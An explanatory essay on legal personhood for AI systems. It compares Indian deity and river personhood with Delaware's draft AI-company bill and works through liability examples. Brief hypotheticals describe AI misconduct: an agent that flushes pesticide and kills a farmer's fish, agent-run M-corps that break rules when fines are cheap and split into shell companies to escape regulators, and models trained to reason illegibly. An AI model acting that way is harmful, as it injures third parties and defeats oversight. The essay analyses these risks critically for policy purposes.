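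For a system without a community, such as an agent that trades on its own account, the watchers would have to be officials or volunteers. Spain lets any person sue on behalf of the Mar Menor lagoon, and that rule could cover an AI system. It would also allow suits by the meddlers Justice Pal feared, including competitors who wanted to see the company's software. Pal's solution, a court-appointed representative, seems safer here because the representative would handle trade secrets.

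An AI system has one advantage over a deity, because it could help to monitor its own guardian, whereas an idol cannot report a theft by its shebait. Solum imagined a trust program that alerted the human trustee whenever a letter threatened a lawsuit. A similar program with access to Keeper's bank account could alert the court if Ruth paid $30,000 to her brother. The court should still have a human auditor, because Ruth needs some control of the software to do her job and could use it to switch off the alerts.

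### An organization of people

Alexander, Simon and Pinard also question whether the AI system would be the person at all. They distinguish fictional legal persons, such as companies, which the law creates and can dissolve, from non-fictional ones, such as human beings, who exist whether or not a court recognizes them. They class rivers and idols as fictional persons. A legislature can create or abolish the legal person associated with the Whanganui, but not the river itself. In their view, making an idol a legal person mostly reorganizes the rights and duties of the people around it, some of whom become its caretakers and can sue in its name.

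An AI system that became a legal person this way would not gain much. Suppose Grandpa owns an art supply business. He is separate from the business and would still be a person if a court dissolved it, but he can run it only because he is already a person. If a company were created around an AI system, the system would still be an object, with no right to direct the company. Nobody minds this limit in the case of a river, because nobody expects a river to marry or run a business.

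For the deity cases, this is close to what Indian judges have said. The Ayodhya judges agreed that only natural persons can enjoy the benefits of an artificial person's property. Solum made a similar point about duties. The legal scholar John Chipman Gray had wondered why anyone would impose a duty on a thing that could neither understand nor obey the law, and Solum replied that making a tree liable for a falling branch would lead some human to call the tree trimmers.

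The description therefore counts against using the deity model to protect an AI system for its own sake, but not against a guardian for Keeper, which serves a human purpose anyway. When the aim is to protect the AI system itself, it is a serious defect that a fictional person's rights can be revoked. In the Dakor case, Justice West said that a court could redirect an endowment's money if the endowment's purpose became useless or harmful. If a court could likewise withdraw an AI system's protections whenever policy changed, it would not be protecting the system the way it protects a child. Alexander, Simon and Pinard add that an AI system might cooperate more readily in return for rights that nobody could take away, which matters for the kind of bargain Greenblatt and Fish tried.

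They would leave today's AI systems as objects. For a small class of future systems with abilities close to a human being's, they tentatively prefer the kind of personhood that humans have, which a government would record by registration, much as it registers a birth. That would remove the need for a guardian in many cases, since an adult of sound mind does not have one. But officials would have to decide which physical thing they were registering, which is difficult when the person exists on servers in several countries. Fictional personhood avoids this problem because a legislature can define the person in a statute however it likes.

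The legal scholar S. M. Solaiman rejected the comparison more firmly. A 2017 paper by Solaiman considered robots alongside companies, idols and chimpanzees and concluded that robots did not meet the requirements for legal personhood. Solaiman was mainly discussing industrial robots with some programmed self-control, so the conclusion does not transfer directly to an agent like Luna. New York courts have refused to make a chimpanzee a legal person even though it can suffer, while Indian courts recognised idols, which cannot suffer, without much difficulty. If the deity cases are the model, evidence that an AI system has feelings is neither necessary nor sufficient for personhood. The Indian courts were concerned with protecting property that people had given for a purpose and that managers might steal.

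*From Slaves to Synths?* concludes that most legal systems could give AI systems some kind of personality now, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. One reason is that outsiders can trace a company's decisions to a human, while even an AI system's makers may not understand its behavior. Personhood could therefore help the makers avoid responsibility. Ruth would reduce this risk for Keeper because her name would be on every contract, but she would understand no better than the company why Keeper had given a particular answer.

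Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) describes "rich ideological confusion" in the adoption of personhood by venture capitalists, environmentalists, Indigenous activists and opponents of abortion. The article discusses Lisa Siraganian's *The Problem of Personhood*, a book about rights for trees, corporations and robots. The variety of supporters is a good reason to ask what each group wants personhood to achieve. It does not show that they are all wrong, because legal personhood can work well for holding temple land in Kanpur and be useless for deciding the status of an embryo.

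### Could a trust do the same job?

Ruth could do much of her work even if Keeper were not a legal person. When people leave money in trust for a pet's care, the animal owns nothing and cannot sue. A human trustee holds the money and must spend it on the animal, and in many American states a court can appoint someone to enforce the trust. The town could put its $2 million into a trust for preserving its history, make Ruth the trustee, and have her pay for Keeper as she would pay for a library.

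*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* calls the pet trust an imperfect model for AI systems, partly because Brad would want Amer to make some of the spending decisions, which nobody expects of a cat. The pet trust is a closer model for a ward like Keeper. The town can choose the legal form before it hands over any money, unlike the Hindu donors whose gifts had no trustees.

The residents could bind Ruth with a trust deed, but not the company that supplies the model. Ruth would most need help if that company decided to switch off or rewrite the old version, and she would then have only the rights the company had agreed to in its contract with the town. A legislature could give her more rights by making Keeper a legal person that its owner may not destroy, or by requiring companies to hand over a working copy before they retire a system. The second rule would not make Keeper a legal person,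 and would probably be easier to pass.

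## What do current laws and bills say about AI systems as persons?

Several American states forbid legal personhood for AI systems. The European Parliament suggested a form of it in 2017 but later abandoned the idea. India, whose courts treat deities as legal persons, does not appear to have a rule on AI personhood either way. In Delaware, a draft bill would allow companies run by AI agents, but nobody had introduced it in the legislature by late November 2026.

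### Lakes, animals and software

In 2022, Idaho passed a one-sentence law denying personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded much the same list from its general definition of "person" in 2023. Utah's H.B. 249 (2024) forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI systems, bodies of water, land, plants, animals, weather and astronomical objects.

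AI systems probably ended up on these lists because legislators were thinking about rights for nature. Campaigners in Utah wanted legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake, and H.B. 249 rules that out. It would also stop a Utah judge from declaring a river a legal person, as the Uttarakhand judges did with the Ganga. But it is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could still pass another one making a lake or an AI system a person.

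An idol is an inanimate object, so the bans would seem to exclude the rule in the Mullick case too. But the bans don't affect corporations, so a Hindu temple in Utah can own its land through a nonprofit corporation, as a church can. A company is also a legal person, and none of these three laws prevents its owners from letting an AI system run it. John Nay, the founder of the company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents this. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) repeats the point. An Ohio bill, House Bill 469, would prevent this. As introduced in 2025, it would bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, and from owning property.

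Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative from Lexington, Kentucky, is proposing a state law to confirm that AI cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The liability provision is meant to ensure that nobody escapes responsibility just by using AI to carry out a crime (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

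Someone who tells an AI system to send fraudulent invoices would already have a poor defense, since the system is a tool. A harder case is an owner who tells an agent to increase sales and later finds that it has defrauded customers. Prosecutors usually have to prove that a defendant had a guilty state of mind, and declaring that the agent is not a person does not prove that the owner had one.

### The electronic person

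In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people whom robots harm. The first was compulsory insurance, and the last was the idea that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause.

More than 150 experts signed an open letter in 2018 against legal personality for AI systems, and the European Commission never proposed it. The Commission's own expert group also advised against it in 2019. The European Parliament, which had earlier suggested the idea, reversed its position in October 2020, stating in a resolution on liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. Since then the European Union has put the duties on companies. Its 2024 AI Act regulates the businesses that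 supply and use AI systems. A revised product liability directive, which member countries must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer.

The European Parliament's 2017 idea of electronic personhood had the same weakness as that year's Ganga ruling, because a robot, like the river, would have become liable for damage without owning anything. The Parliament also suggested a compensation fund, but once a fund or an insurer pays the victims, the robot's own liability adds little.

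### India

Indian statutes often define "person" to include an "artificial juridical person". The 1961 income tax statute uses this phrase, and the 2023 data protection statute uses a similar one. "Artificial" here means that the law created the person. The phrase covers deities and does not refer to artificial intelligence.

Indian officials have come closest to the question of AI personhood in intellectual property. In 2020 the Copyright Office registered a painting with an AI tool called RAGHAV as co-author with a human, and in 2021 it gave notice that it intended to withdraw the registration. The Patent Office objected to an application naming the AI system DABUS as inventor because DABUS was not a person. In 2021 a parliamentary committee recommended a separate category of rights for AI-related inventions, but people would hold those rights. In November 2025 the electronics ministry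 issued guidelines that recommended relying on existing laws for now and dividing responsibility among those who develop, deploy and use AI systems.

An Indian judge who wanted to make an AI system a legal person would have to reason from the deity cases. The Ayodhya judgment allows such reasoning only where existing law leaves a gap, and in 2023 the Supreme Court refused to extend personality to non-human entities in general. A court might still recognize a fund given for an AI system's upkeep, because the deity cases protect gifts made for a purpose.

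### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, and their taxes and fees supply about a third of the state's revenue. In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency with a fixed value. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware, a local news site. The state had already started this work through a subcommittee that followed a resolution of the state legislature (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025).

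The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2 with no named sponsor, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. For now, AICs would be confined to a regulatory sandbox, a program in which the state supervises an experiment and waives some rules for participants. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each company could run its test for up to 24 months.

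An AIC has one owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. The company can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. It can do any lawful business except banking. The agent must keep a signed record of everything it does. If the company loses its agent, the member has to run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days.

Under the draft, the legal person is the company. An AI agent counts as a "person" only where that word refers to the manager, so the agent owns nothing and has no rights against anyone. The company is the kind of fictional person that Alexander, Simon and Pinard described, with the AI system still an object inside it. It is doubtful that Utah would object, because a Utah court could recognize the company without recognizing the agent as a person.

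Two limits come from the draft's definitions. A human being can be a member, but only companies and other entities can apply to the sandbox, so Mary the vet would have to apply through Mary Inc. Each AIC can also test its business only with "counterparties", a term that covers entities but not individuals. Read literally, this means an AIC could not sell to ordinary shoppers. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) opens with Luna's shop in San Francisco, which would not fit this rule. The drafters may not have intended to exclude individuals, since the application form also covers risks to the public.

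### What an AIC knows

AI systems are hard to sue because many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and even a system's makers may not be able to say why it did something. Under Section 81-103 of the draft, courts would presume that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". They would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that a prudent human being would have foreseen.

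This presumption could help claimants a great deal. If an AIC sells a heater after the maker has recalled it, and the recall notice was in the agent's training data, the buyer does not have to show that the agent considered the notice. Because modern AI systems train on so much text, the presumption would cover an enormous amount of information. The draft does not explain what evidence would defeat it, so judges would have to decide.

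The presumptions apply to the agent and the company but not to the member, who has more money.

### When does the member pay?

The basic rule is limited liability, the same protection Mary gets from Mary Inc. A claimant also cannot hold the member liable by arguing that the company was just its tool or agent, provided the company was "adequately capitalized" when the harmful act happened. To meet that standard, the company must have enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum sum set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that sum in cash or something close to it.

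The member does have to pay in some circumstances, even if the company has enough capital. One is using the company for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" broadly, to include cases where the member should have known the conduct was of a prohibited kind. Another is letting the company do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. The member also remains liable for its own conduct under other law. If Mary Inc. carelessly gave its agent the wrong instructions, a victim could try to sue Mary Inc.

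Suppose Mary Inc. forms an AIC to sell flea treatments to other veterinary clinics. The Secretary of State has set the minimum at $100,000, and Mary Inc. puts in $150,000 in cash. The agent prints the wrong dose on the labels, some animals die, and the clinics win $400,000 from the AIC.

The company had enough capital when it printed the labels, so Mary Inc. seems to be safe from liability. If so, the clinics would share $150,000 and lose the other $250,000. However, the draft also requires the member to keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and lets a creditor enforce that duty. A company with $400,000 in debts and a $100,000 minimum needs more than $500,000 in assets, so Mary Inc. would owe it more than $350,000, and the clinics would recover the full $400,000.

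A judge would have to choose between these two readings, because they conflict. The shield excludes liability "by way of contribution", which supports Mary Inc., but the duty to contribute would mean very little if it ended as soon as the AIC got into trouble. Mary Inc. could also dissolve the AIC when the first complaint arrived and argue that its duty to fund the AIC had ended.

Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities*, on a corporate law blog, that the business law scholar Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give its owners the protection the drafters intend. The example suggests she is right to question this. If the contribution duty prevails, an AIC protects its owners less than an ordinary company does, and few businesses would have a reason to form one.

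Mary's house is probably safe on either reading. The sandbox admits only entities as members, so the AIC's member is Mary Inc. rather than Mary, and a victim would have to get past both the AIC and Mary Inc. to reach her house.

### The member compared with a shebait

The member owes the AIC fiduciary duties of loyalty and care, much as a shebait must act loyally for the deity. Most of the member's powers differ from a shebait's.

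| | Member of an AIC | Shebait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs things day to day | No, the AI agent does | Yes |
| Puts in own money | Yes, at the start and when capital runs short | No |
| Takes income | Yes, if enough capital remains | Usually a customary share |
| Changes the purpose | Yes, by filing an amendment | No |
| Sells the position | Yes, to an eligible buyer | Generally no |
| Ends the legal person | Yes, at any time | No |
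| Keeps what is left | Yes, after the debts | No |
| Others who can sue in its name | A creditor, for unpaid capital | A worshipper, if the shebait fails |
| If nobody holds the position | The company dissolves | A court can appoint a manager |

The member is an owner who has accepted some duties. Unlike a shebait or the founder of an endowment, the member can take out any money the company does not need and can close the company at will.

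The eighth row matters most if the member is dishonest. If Mary Inc. sold its old office furniture to the AIC for ten times its value, it would breach the duty of loyalty. Only the member can sue in the AIC's name to enforce the AIC's rights under the draft, so Mary Inc. would have to sue itself. Justice Lort-Williams solved the same problem in the Shee family's case by letting a relative sue for the idol, but Delaware's draft has no provision for such a next friend. Creditors, the Secretary of State and the Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to dissolve the AIC or order another remedy, which protects people the AIC owes money.

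This is reasonable for Mary Inc., because the money is its own once the creditors are safe. It would be a bad arrangement for the fishing town. If the town put its $2 million into an AIC to maintain Keeper, the company that served as member could change the AIC's purpose and take out the spare money, and the residents would have no right to complain.

The rule in the last row would be just as awkward. The Supreme Court of India held that a gift to the Sikh scripture survived even without a manager, but an AIC ends when it has no member. A member that goes bankrupt automatically loses its membership. A human member, if the state ever allows one outside the sandbox, would also lose membership on dying or needing a guardian.

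The sole-member rule also contradicts how supporters describe the bill. Nay and his co-author Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, write that the AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", and the bill's main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that agents might file lawsuits. But under section 81-702, only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. In that respect the member is a guardian, since the AIC can be a party to a case but needs somebody else to bring it.

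### The off switch

Lord Shaw held that the custodian of a family idol could not destroy it, but Delaware's draft sandbox rules would require applicants to swear that they have the "technical and operational ability" to terminate their AI agent, at the end of the test or earlier if the state withdraws permission. Applicants would also have to describe emergency measures for stopping the agent if it does something unauthorized. These provisions protect outsiders, and the draft includes no protections for the agent.

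The applicant swears to this ability, but the draft does not require a demonstration. A company that rents its AI system from a laboratory could presumably meet the requirement by cutting off the agent's access to its accounts. The draft's wording leaves open whether the state would expect the company only to stop the agent from acting for it, or to make sure that no copy of the agent is running anywhere, which is harder.

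The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary appoints, administers the sandbox and can order an AIC dissolved at once. They need only reasonable grounds to believe that the member is breaking the rules, committing a crime, going outside the approved plan, or about to do something "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents". The member can appeal to a committee with ten voting members. The Secretary chairs the committee and appoints two of its voting members, and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court has a seat. No one can appeal the committee's decision to a court.

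Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe a milder process, in which officials "ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve" an AIC. The draft lets officials apply to the court but does not require the Secretary to do so. Acting fast makes sense when an agent may be causing ongoing harm, but it is less clear why a judge could not review the decision afterwards, as Indian courts do with almost everything a shebait does.

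After the company is dissolved, victims can still make claims. Known claimants get at least 120 days, and others have three years from a published notice. They can recover from the company's remaining assets, and from the member up to the value of what it received after the dissolution. For victims who may not yet know that they have been hurt, the court can appoint a guardian ad litem, someone who represents a person who cannot appear in a particular case. This is the only guardian in the draft whose job is to speak for somebody in court.

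### The dispute over the bill

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez set out the supporters' case in *Fortune* in July 2026. They argue that AI agents will trade whether or not the law allows it, so it is better to give each one a legal identity that people can find and sue. They expect the business to move offshore, beyond the reach of courts, if the United States offers no such form. They compare the AIC with the modern corporation and the series LLC, which were also controversial at first.

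Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee behind the draft, told its members in June that nobody is clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong. As an example of the technology's arrival, he said the investment bank Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. That is an odd example, because a large bank is easy to find and sue. Andon Labs would be too, if Luna cheated a supplier. For agents like these, an AIC would place a smaller defendant between claimants and the larger one. It would do nothing about an agent that nobody admits to owning, since somebody has to apply and put in cash. I doubt that operators who want anonymity would choose a program that requires audits.

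The conditions give supporters a better argument. An AIC must hold capital, log its agent's actions, and tell every business it deals with who is behind it, when the test ends and where to complain. American law does not generally require all of this from a company that simply deploys an agent. Whether a business would accept the conditions depends on how much it values the shield, which is why Zeberkiewicz calls the shield the incentive to join. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield looked too generous and that nobody had justified it properly, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

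Critics have also looked at who would gain. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state's revenues. But at the draft's annual tax of $1,000, 20,000 AICs would raise $20 million, about one percent of what the state collects from companies now. The *Fortune* article presents a more direct conflict of interest. The official who would run the program wrote it with the chief executive of Norm Ai, the firm leading the partnership that is developing the program, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*.

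*Brave New World*, a post on the directors' and officers' insurance blog The D&O Diary, calls the AIC a new challenge for that industry. The draft lets an AIC buy insurance but does not require it, and it excludes very few kinds of business. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" but added that no company would do this in practice. Delaware could not waive the federal licensing rules for nuclear plants, but the exchange shows how little the drafters relied on the text to keep dangerous businesses out.

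The draft also exempts anything a company submits to the sandbox's officials from Delaware's freedom of information law, even though Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want to test AI companies "in daylight". Officials can share these submissions with other agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries. The public would see the certificate that names the company, its member and its purpose, and eventually a report from the committee. If regulators investigated an AIC after a complaint, the member could not publish the results unless some law required it.

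Some of this secrecy protects trade secrets, which businesses would otherwise refuse to hand over. Keeping the results of an investigation secret is harder to justify. A supplier deciding whether to deal with an AIC would have nothing to read like the annual accounts of the Whanganui River's guardians.

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee in Congress, opened an investigation into "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency", according to a committee press release republished by Targeted News Service. In a letter to Meyer on October 26, 2026, he asked for documents on safety assessments and on the industry's part in the proposal, and warned that the investigation could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Like Camuel, who is from the same state but the opposite party, Comer is worried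 about people using AI to escape responsibility.

In November, Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, raised a broader objection. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre 2026) argues against personhood for advanced AI systems, including the kind that companies have. It recommends that natural persons stay in control and that AI systems be registered and make decisions people can read. An AIC would have a registration number and a signed log, but a human would control it only indirectly, by running the company that owns it.

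The bill has not advanced since June. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027, and Quinn reported on November 19 that it was still a draft. Because it imposes a tax and fees, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

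## Would a guardian make anyone answer for harm an AI system causes?

A guardian would only partly solve the problem of accountability. She gives the victim someone to name in a lawsuit, but she brings no money to pay damages, and she owes her loyalty to the AI system, not to the people it hurts. Accountability depends on whom the victim can sue, whose money pays, and who can change the conduct so that the harm does not happen again. When a careless driver with good savings hits a parked car, the driver fills all three roles. When an AI system with a guardian causes harm, a different party may fill each one.

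### Ten million dollars of dead fish

In an invented example, Dana owns a fish farm downstream from a greenhouse company, which uses an AI agent to order, store and mix its chemicals. An employee tells the agent to make room for the next day's delivery. The agent flushes a full tank of pesticide into the stream, killing $10 million worth of Dana's fish. She has never dealt with the company, so she had no chance to ask how safe the agent was.

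Under object classification, the present approach, Dana can sue the greenhouse company that deployed the agent, the laboratory that developed its model, and in theory the employee who used it. The greenhouse company has $3 million in assets and a $2 million insurance policy, and the employee owns little of value besides a car. The laboratory could easily pay the whole $10 million, but Dana would probably have to show that the model was defective, and the laboratory would have several defenses.

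*Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes some of the defenses companies have raised. A mother sued Character.AI in a Florida federal court over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had been talking to its chatbot for months. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that product liability law did not apply because the chatbot was a service, and that the chatbot's words were speech its users had a right to receive. Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument in May 2025. California has since barred another defense through AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026. According to *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm on its own. The person suing would still have to prove the rest of the case.

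She collects $5 million if she proves only that the greenhouse company was careless, and all $10 million if she also wins against the laboratory. Either company could prevent a repeat, the greenhouse company by putting a lock on the valve and the laboratory by retraining the model, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to do it.

Suppose the legislature makes the agent a legal person on the model of a Hindu deity, with an estate of $2 million and a manager who must account to a court. Dana sues the estate. The Indian cases do not settle whether an accident victim can collect from a deity's land, so assume that the judge lets her. If he protects the estate's purpose and gives her only the income, at four percent she receives $80,000 a year and waits 125 years to be paid in full. If he lets her take the capital, she gets $2 million and the estate is empty. The manager's duty to account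 does little for her, because it would make him repay anything he had stolen but would not make an honest manager add money to an estate that was always too small.

A shebait has to protect the deity's property, so a conscientious manager would hire a lawyer and fight Dana's claim, much as the committee at Guruvayur fought the claim of the man injured by its elephant.

In the third version, the agent belongs to a shielded company holding $1 million, like the ones in Delaware's draft bill. Dana collects $1 million, or more if a judge reads the draft's rule on topping up capital in her favor. The owner can still change the agent's instructions. But an accident can cost the owner no more than $1 million, so the owner has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing one.

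In the last version, the agent is a legal person with no property, and its guardian, Paul, is personally liable for everything it does. Dana wins a judgment for $10 million. Paul's house and savings are worth $600,000, so she collects that and Paul goes bankrupt.

| Regime | Whom Dana can sue | What she collects | Who can prevent a repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object classification | The greenhouse company, the laboratory, the employee | $5 million, or $10 million if she proves a defect in the model | The greenhouse company and the laboratory |
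| Estate with a manager | The estate | Up to $2 million | The manager, if he controls the agent |
| Shielded company | The company | $1 million | Its owner |
| Personally liable guardian | The guardian | $600,000 | The guardian, if he controls the agent |

In the last three rows, the new legal person is assumed to replace the old defendants, but personhood does not require that. If Dana could sue the estate as well as the greenhouse company, she could reach $7 million without proving anything about the model, which is better than today. If the estate were the only defendant, she would be at least $3 million worse off. So the legislature's decision about the old defendants matters more to her than the form it chooses for the new one. The elephant cases help little because the temple bodies were defendants from the start, and no judge had to choose between them and the god.

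### The office nobody should want

In 2017, Uttarakhand's government complained that nobody knew who would compensate flood victims, which raised the question of whether a river's guardians were themselves liable. Making the guardians pay would have deterred officials from taking the role, but if the guardians were not liable, victims could claim only against the river, which owned nothing.

Paul faces the same problem. Suppose the guardian's job pays $15,000 a year and carries a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 million accident. Paul cannot lose more than the $600,000 he has, so his average loss is only $600 a year, far less than his pay. Most people with a house would still refuse to risk it for $15,000, but people without one might gladly accept. A rule of full personal liability can therefore still attract guardians, but they will be people with no assets for Dana to recover.

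Argentina may test this. President Javier Milei proposed "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026 (Brakel, *Should AIs be people too?*, 2026). The bill still requires each one to have a human legal representative and a human promoter (roughly, the person who sets a company up) with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, 2026). In New York in September, though, Milei promised "limited liability" for AI companies (El Mostrador, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026). He may have meant only the investors. If he meant the promoter too, Argentina will have replaced unlimited liability with limited liability, which is also a bad answer, in about three months.

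The deity cases suggest a way between them. A shebait is personally liable for what he steals or wastes, while the estate pays debts properly incurred for the worship. New Zealand's statute similarly protects the Whanganui's guardians from personal liability if they act in good faith. On this pattern, Paul would pay if he had ignored reports that the agent was opening valves without asking, but not if it did something nobody could have foreseen. Limiting liability in this way would make it possible to find people willing to serve as guardians.

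It does not pay Dana, however. If the guardian is blameless and the estate holds $2 million, she is still $8 million short. The deity cases rarely show this gap because most of the people with claims were lenders, who could inquire before they lent. Dana had no chance to inquire beforehand, so the remaining $8 million has to come from an insurer, the greenhouse company or the laboratory.

### Many small companies, one model

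In a paper posted in November 2026, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examined where the missing money would come from. The abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when people would still have enough reason to be careful under it. He finds that AI entities differ from ordinary firms in three ways, all of which make things worse for people like Dana.

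AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them. Suppose a regulator requires $100,000 of capital for every agent a company runs. An owner with 100 agents in one company must put in $10 million, and if one agent does $10 million of damage, the victim can collect all of it. If the owner instead forms 100 companies with one agent each, the total capital is still $10 million, but the victim can reach only $100,000. Even with five agents to a company, the victim can reach only $500,000, and the owner avoids 95 percent of the loss. Zucca makes the same general point, that entities of only a few units keep most of the protection from liability.

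India has a mild version of this problem. The two deities in Bihar shared one management committee, but each received its own allowance under the land ceiling because the Supreme Court applied the limit to each legal person rather than to each manager. Zucca would instead add up liability across all the entities that one owner controls.

The next difference is that thousands of entities may run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have one agent and $100,000 of capital, and each agent has a one percent chance every year of doing $1 million of damage. If the accidents are independent, about ten happen each year, costing about $10 million in total. An insurer that charges each company $12,000 a year takes in $12 million and can usually pay the claims.

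If the danger comes from a defect in the shared model, the average damage is the same, but nothing happens in 99 years out of 100. In the other year, all 1,000 agents fail and cause $1 billion in damage. The insurer cannot pay that out of $12 million in premiums. The companies' capital comes to $100 million, and the victims lose the other $900 million.

Only the developer can remove the defect. Suppose that would cost $3 million a year, which is clearly worth spending because the defect causes an average of $10 million of damage a year. If the developer has to pay only five percent of the loss that the companies cannot cover, it pays $45 million in the bad year, or an average of $450,000 a year, so it saves money by leaving the defect alone. If it has to pay all of that loss, it pays an average of $9 million a year, so it fixes the defect.

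The five percent figure comes from finance, where a lender that bundles its loans and sells them to investors generally has to keep at least that much of the risk. Zucca compares AI developers to such a lender. The companies that deploy the model absorb the first losses, and the victims absorb the rest. Investors in loans can demand a lower price for a riskier bundle, but Dana never agreed to carry any risk, and nobody paid her to.

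Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss the deployers cannot pay, and the full harm if nobody can observe its safety work. Presumably this is because customers who can see the work will pay for it. In the example, the companies lose an average of $1 million a year from their own capital, so they would pay up to that much more for a model they knew to be safe. If they cannot tell whether a model is safe, they will not pay extra, and the developer will take the right amount of care only if it bears the whole $10 million.

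The last difference is in how regulators set capital. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5 percent standard, which roughly means an insurer must be able to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the shared failure comes once in 300 years, a rule like that requires no capital for it. Preventing the failure would not lower anyone's capital requirement, so the rule gives no one an incentive to try. Zucca would therefore judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent, and would make developers hold their own capital against defects in their models.

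These results depend on owners and developers responding mainly to money they might have to pay. A laboratory whose model damaged 1,000 businesses on one day would also lose customers, so it probably has more reason to be careful than the potential payments alone would give it. But customers mostly leave over harm to themselves, and these businesses are not its customers.

This is a problem for guardianship, because even if each of the 1,000 agents had an honest, careful guardian who kept perfect accounts, none of the guardians could have found the defect or paid for the damage.

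### "The Rights Monster"

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre reach a more sweeping conclusion in their November 2026 working paper, *The Rights Monster*. Because software can copy itself, they reject both routes by which an AI system might become a legal person.

The first is the way human beings qualify as persons. They argue that it requires a unified, lasting consciousness capable of good and bad feelings. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how the networks are built. They also think any consciousness the networks did have would be the wrong kind, partly because today's systems work as swarms, with no single enduring subject. They want developers to build networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying the networks rights does not wrong anyone.

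The other route is through a company run entirely by AI, called a machine corporation, or M-corp. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, explains that companies have gained many of the rights of persons over several centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and that an AI system running a company would inherit them all. A legislature could give AI systems most of the rights of a company without voting on AI personhood. Markovic notes that state bans on AI personhood would do little to stop this.

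Nobody at an M-corp can go to prison. If breaking a rule earns $5 million and carries a one in five chance of a $10 million fine, the expected fine is $2 million, so a company that cares only about money breaks the rule. A human-run competitor has the same financial incentive, but its directors also have to consider the risk of prison. Prosecutors who wanted to prove what an M-corp intended would have to look for evidence in the agent's reasoning logs, which could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read.

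In the most alarming scenario, as Markovic summarizes it, thousands of M-corps are registered in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator goes after one of them, the group files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. Zucca's owner also splits a business to limit the assets each victim can reach, but Hoel and Aguirre's M-corps keep splitting while the victim is in court.

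This is possible, but there is not yet a pattern of cases. The Marshall Islands already recognizes decentralized autonomous organizations, which follow rules written in software. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls them the closest thing to an exception to the rule that a human being ultimately answers for every legal person, but adds that the countries that recognize them still require human input and registration.

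Hoel and Aguirre recommend that every company have at least one identifiable person who has real control over it and is responsible for what it does. They want a national registry that ties each agent to a human supervisor through an ID like a license plate, and a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read. Developers of opaque agents would bear more of the liability for harm, and international standards against money laundering could shut M-corps out of the banking system.

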